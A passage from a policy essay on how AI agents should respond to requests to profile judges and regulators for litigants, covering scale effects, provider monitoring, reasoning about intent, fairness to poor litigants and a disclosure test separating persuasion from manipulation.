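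A lawyer who misjudges a judge harms one client, but an agent may repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. If it wrongly describes a judge as hostile to tenants, hundreds of them might give up good cases. Even good advice can stop working when too many people follow it. A judge who receives 300 similar letters about hospital visits may stop believing any of them, including the true ones. Agents should help each tenant present their own evidence instead of giving every tenant the explanation that worked best in the past.

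Because it serves many users, the company can also see patterns that no single user can. If forty accounts ask about the same regulator's children in one week, the company could notice a campaign that looks harmless within each conversation. Anthropic says it monitors use to enforce its policy. But monitoring means analysing private conversations, some of them about lawsuits, so a company that looks for threats to judges also has to protect what it learns about litigants.

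### Objections

One objection to the third policy is that an agent can't verify intent. A stalker can claim to be a tenant, and a campaign firm can claim to be a newspaper. OpenAI's *Model Spec* accepts a similar risk. It says a model should explain common shoplifting methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent theft, although a thief could pose as a shopkeeper and ask the same question. The *Model Spec* treats that as misuse by the person rather than a failure by the model.

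An agent can decide what to share by considering everyone who might send the same request, without working out who is lying. Suppose 10,000 people ask about named judges and ten of them intend harm. Giving out home addresses would help those ten and be of almost no use to the other 9,990, who can write to the court. Refusal rates would be useful to the 9,990, and the ten would learn little that could help them threaten anyone. The agent can therefore refuse requests for addresses and answer requests for refusal rates.

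This reasoning is weaker when the same information is very useful to both groups. A detailed account of which arguments have failed before a judge helps an honest lawyer, but it also helps someone who wants to force an unfair settlement on an opponent who doesn't have it. The agent can't prevent that, but it can at least give the opponent the same account if the opponent asks.

The opponent may not be able to ask, which leads to the objection that refusals favour rich litigants. Large firms can buy forecasts, hire investigators and phone former clerks. This is a strong argument against refusing all profiling, because the tenant would lose a free source of information and her landlord's lawyers would lose very little. It is weaker against the third policy, which gives the tenant the count, the rules and help with her argument. Her landlord's lawyers couldn't properly use most of what that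 policy withholds either.

Even if the agent refuses, a rich company could still get a file on a regulator's private life from an investigator or a downloadable model that has no rules against it. Giving everyone else the same file would not make the contest fairer, because the regulator would face pressure from more people. Refusing only keeps the agent from adding to the harm, and stopping the investigator is the law's responsibility.

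The developers' rules on legal advice may disadvantage poor litigants more than a ban on compiling files on judges' private lives would. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review individual legal advice before someone relies on it, and OpenAI prohibits tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is involved. These rules protect people from bad advice, but a tenants' group that wants to offer a free assistant would have to pay a lawyer, find a volunteer or limit the assistant to general information. Anthropic's rules exempt general information, which would probably include a judge's published rules and overall refusal rate.

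The hardest objection is that tailoring shades into manipulation, since both involve studying a person and choosing the words most likely to work. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. This separates an honest brief from a fake citizen's letter, but a letter can also manipulate without containing a false statement, for example by mentioning a regulator's dead brother.

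The third of the four questions handles that case better. Suppose the judge read in the tenant's notes, "Put the hospital letter first, because this judge looks for documents." The letter would still be evidence of the reason for the delay. If the regulator read in the company's notes, "Mention his brother, because he can't think clearly about it," he would probably discount the company's letter or report it.

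The test should be whether the method gives the official a reason that still counts after disclosure, not whether disclosure weakens the message at all. Disclosure reduced persuasion in the chatbot experiment, and people may discount even good arguments when they know that someone wants to persuade them. Judges already know that lawyers want to persuade them, so disclosure should do little to weaken an honest brief.

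Using public data doesn't by itself make a method legitimate. Suppose an agent reads a judge's published rulings and finds that the judge awards women less than men for the same injury. A lawyer for an insurance company could exploit this by mentioning as often as possible that the claimant is a woman. Every word in the brief might be true, but the lawyer could never tell the court why it is written that way, so the agent should refuse to help write it. The claimant's lawyer could cite the same finding in an open request for a different judge, and the agent should help with that.
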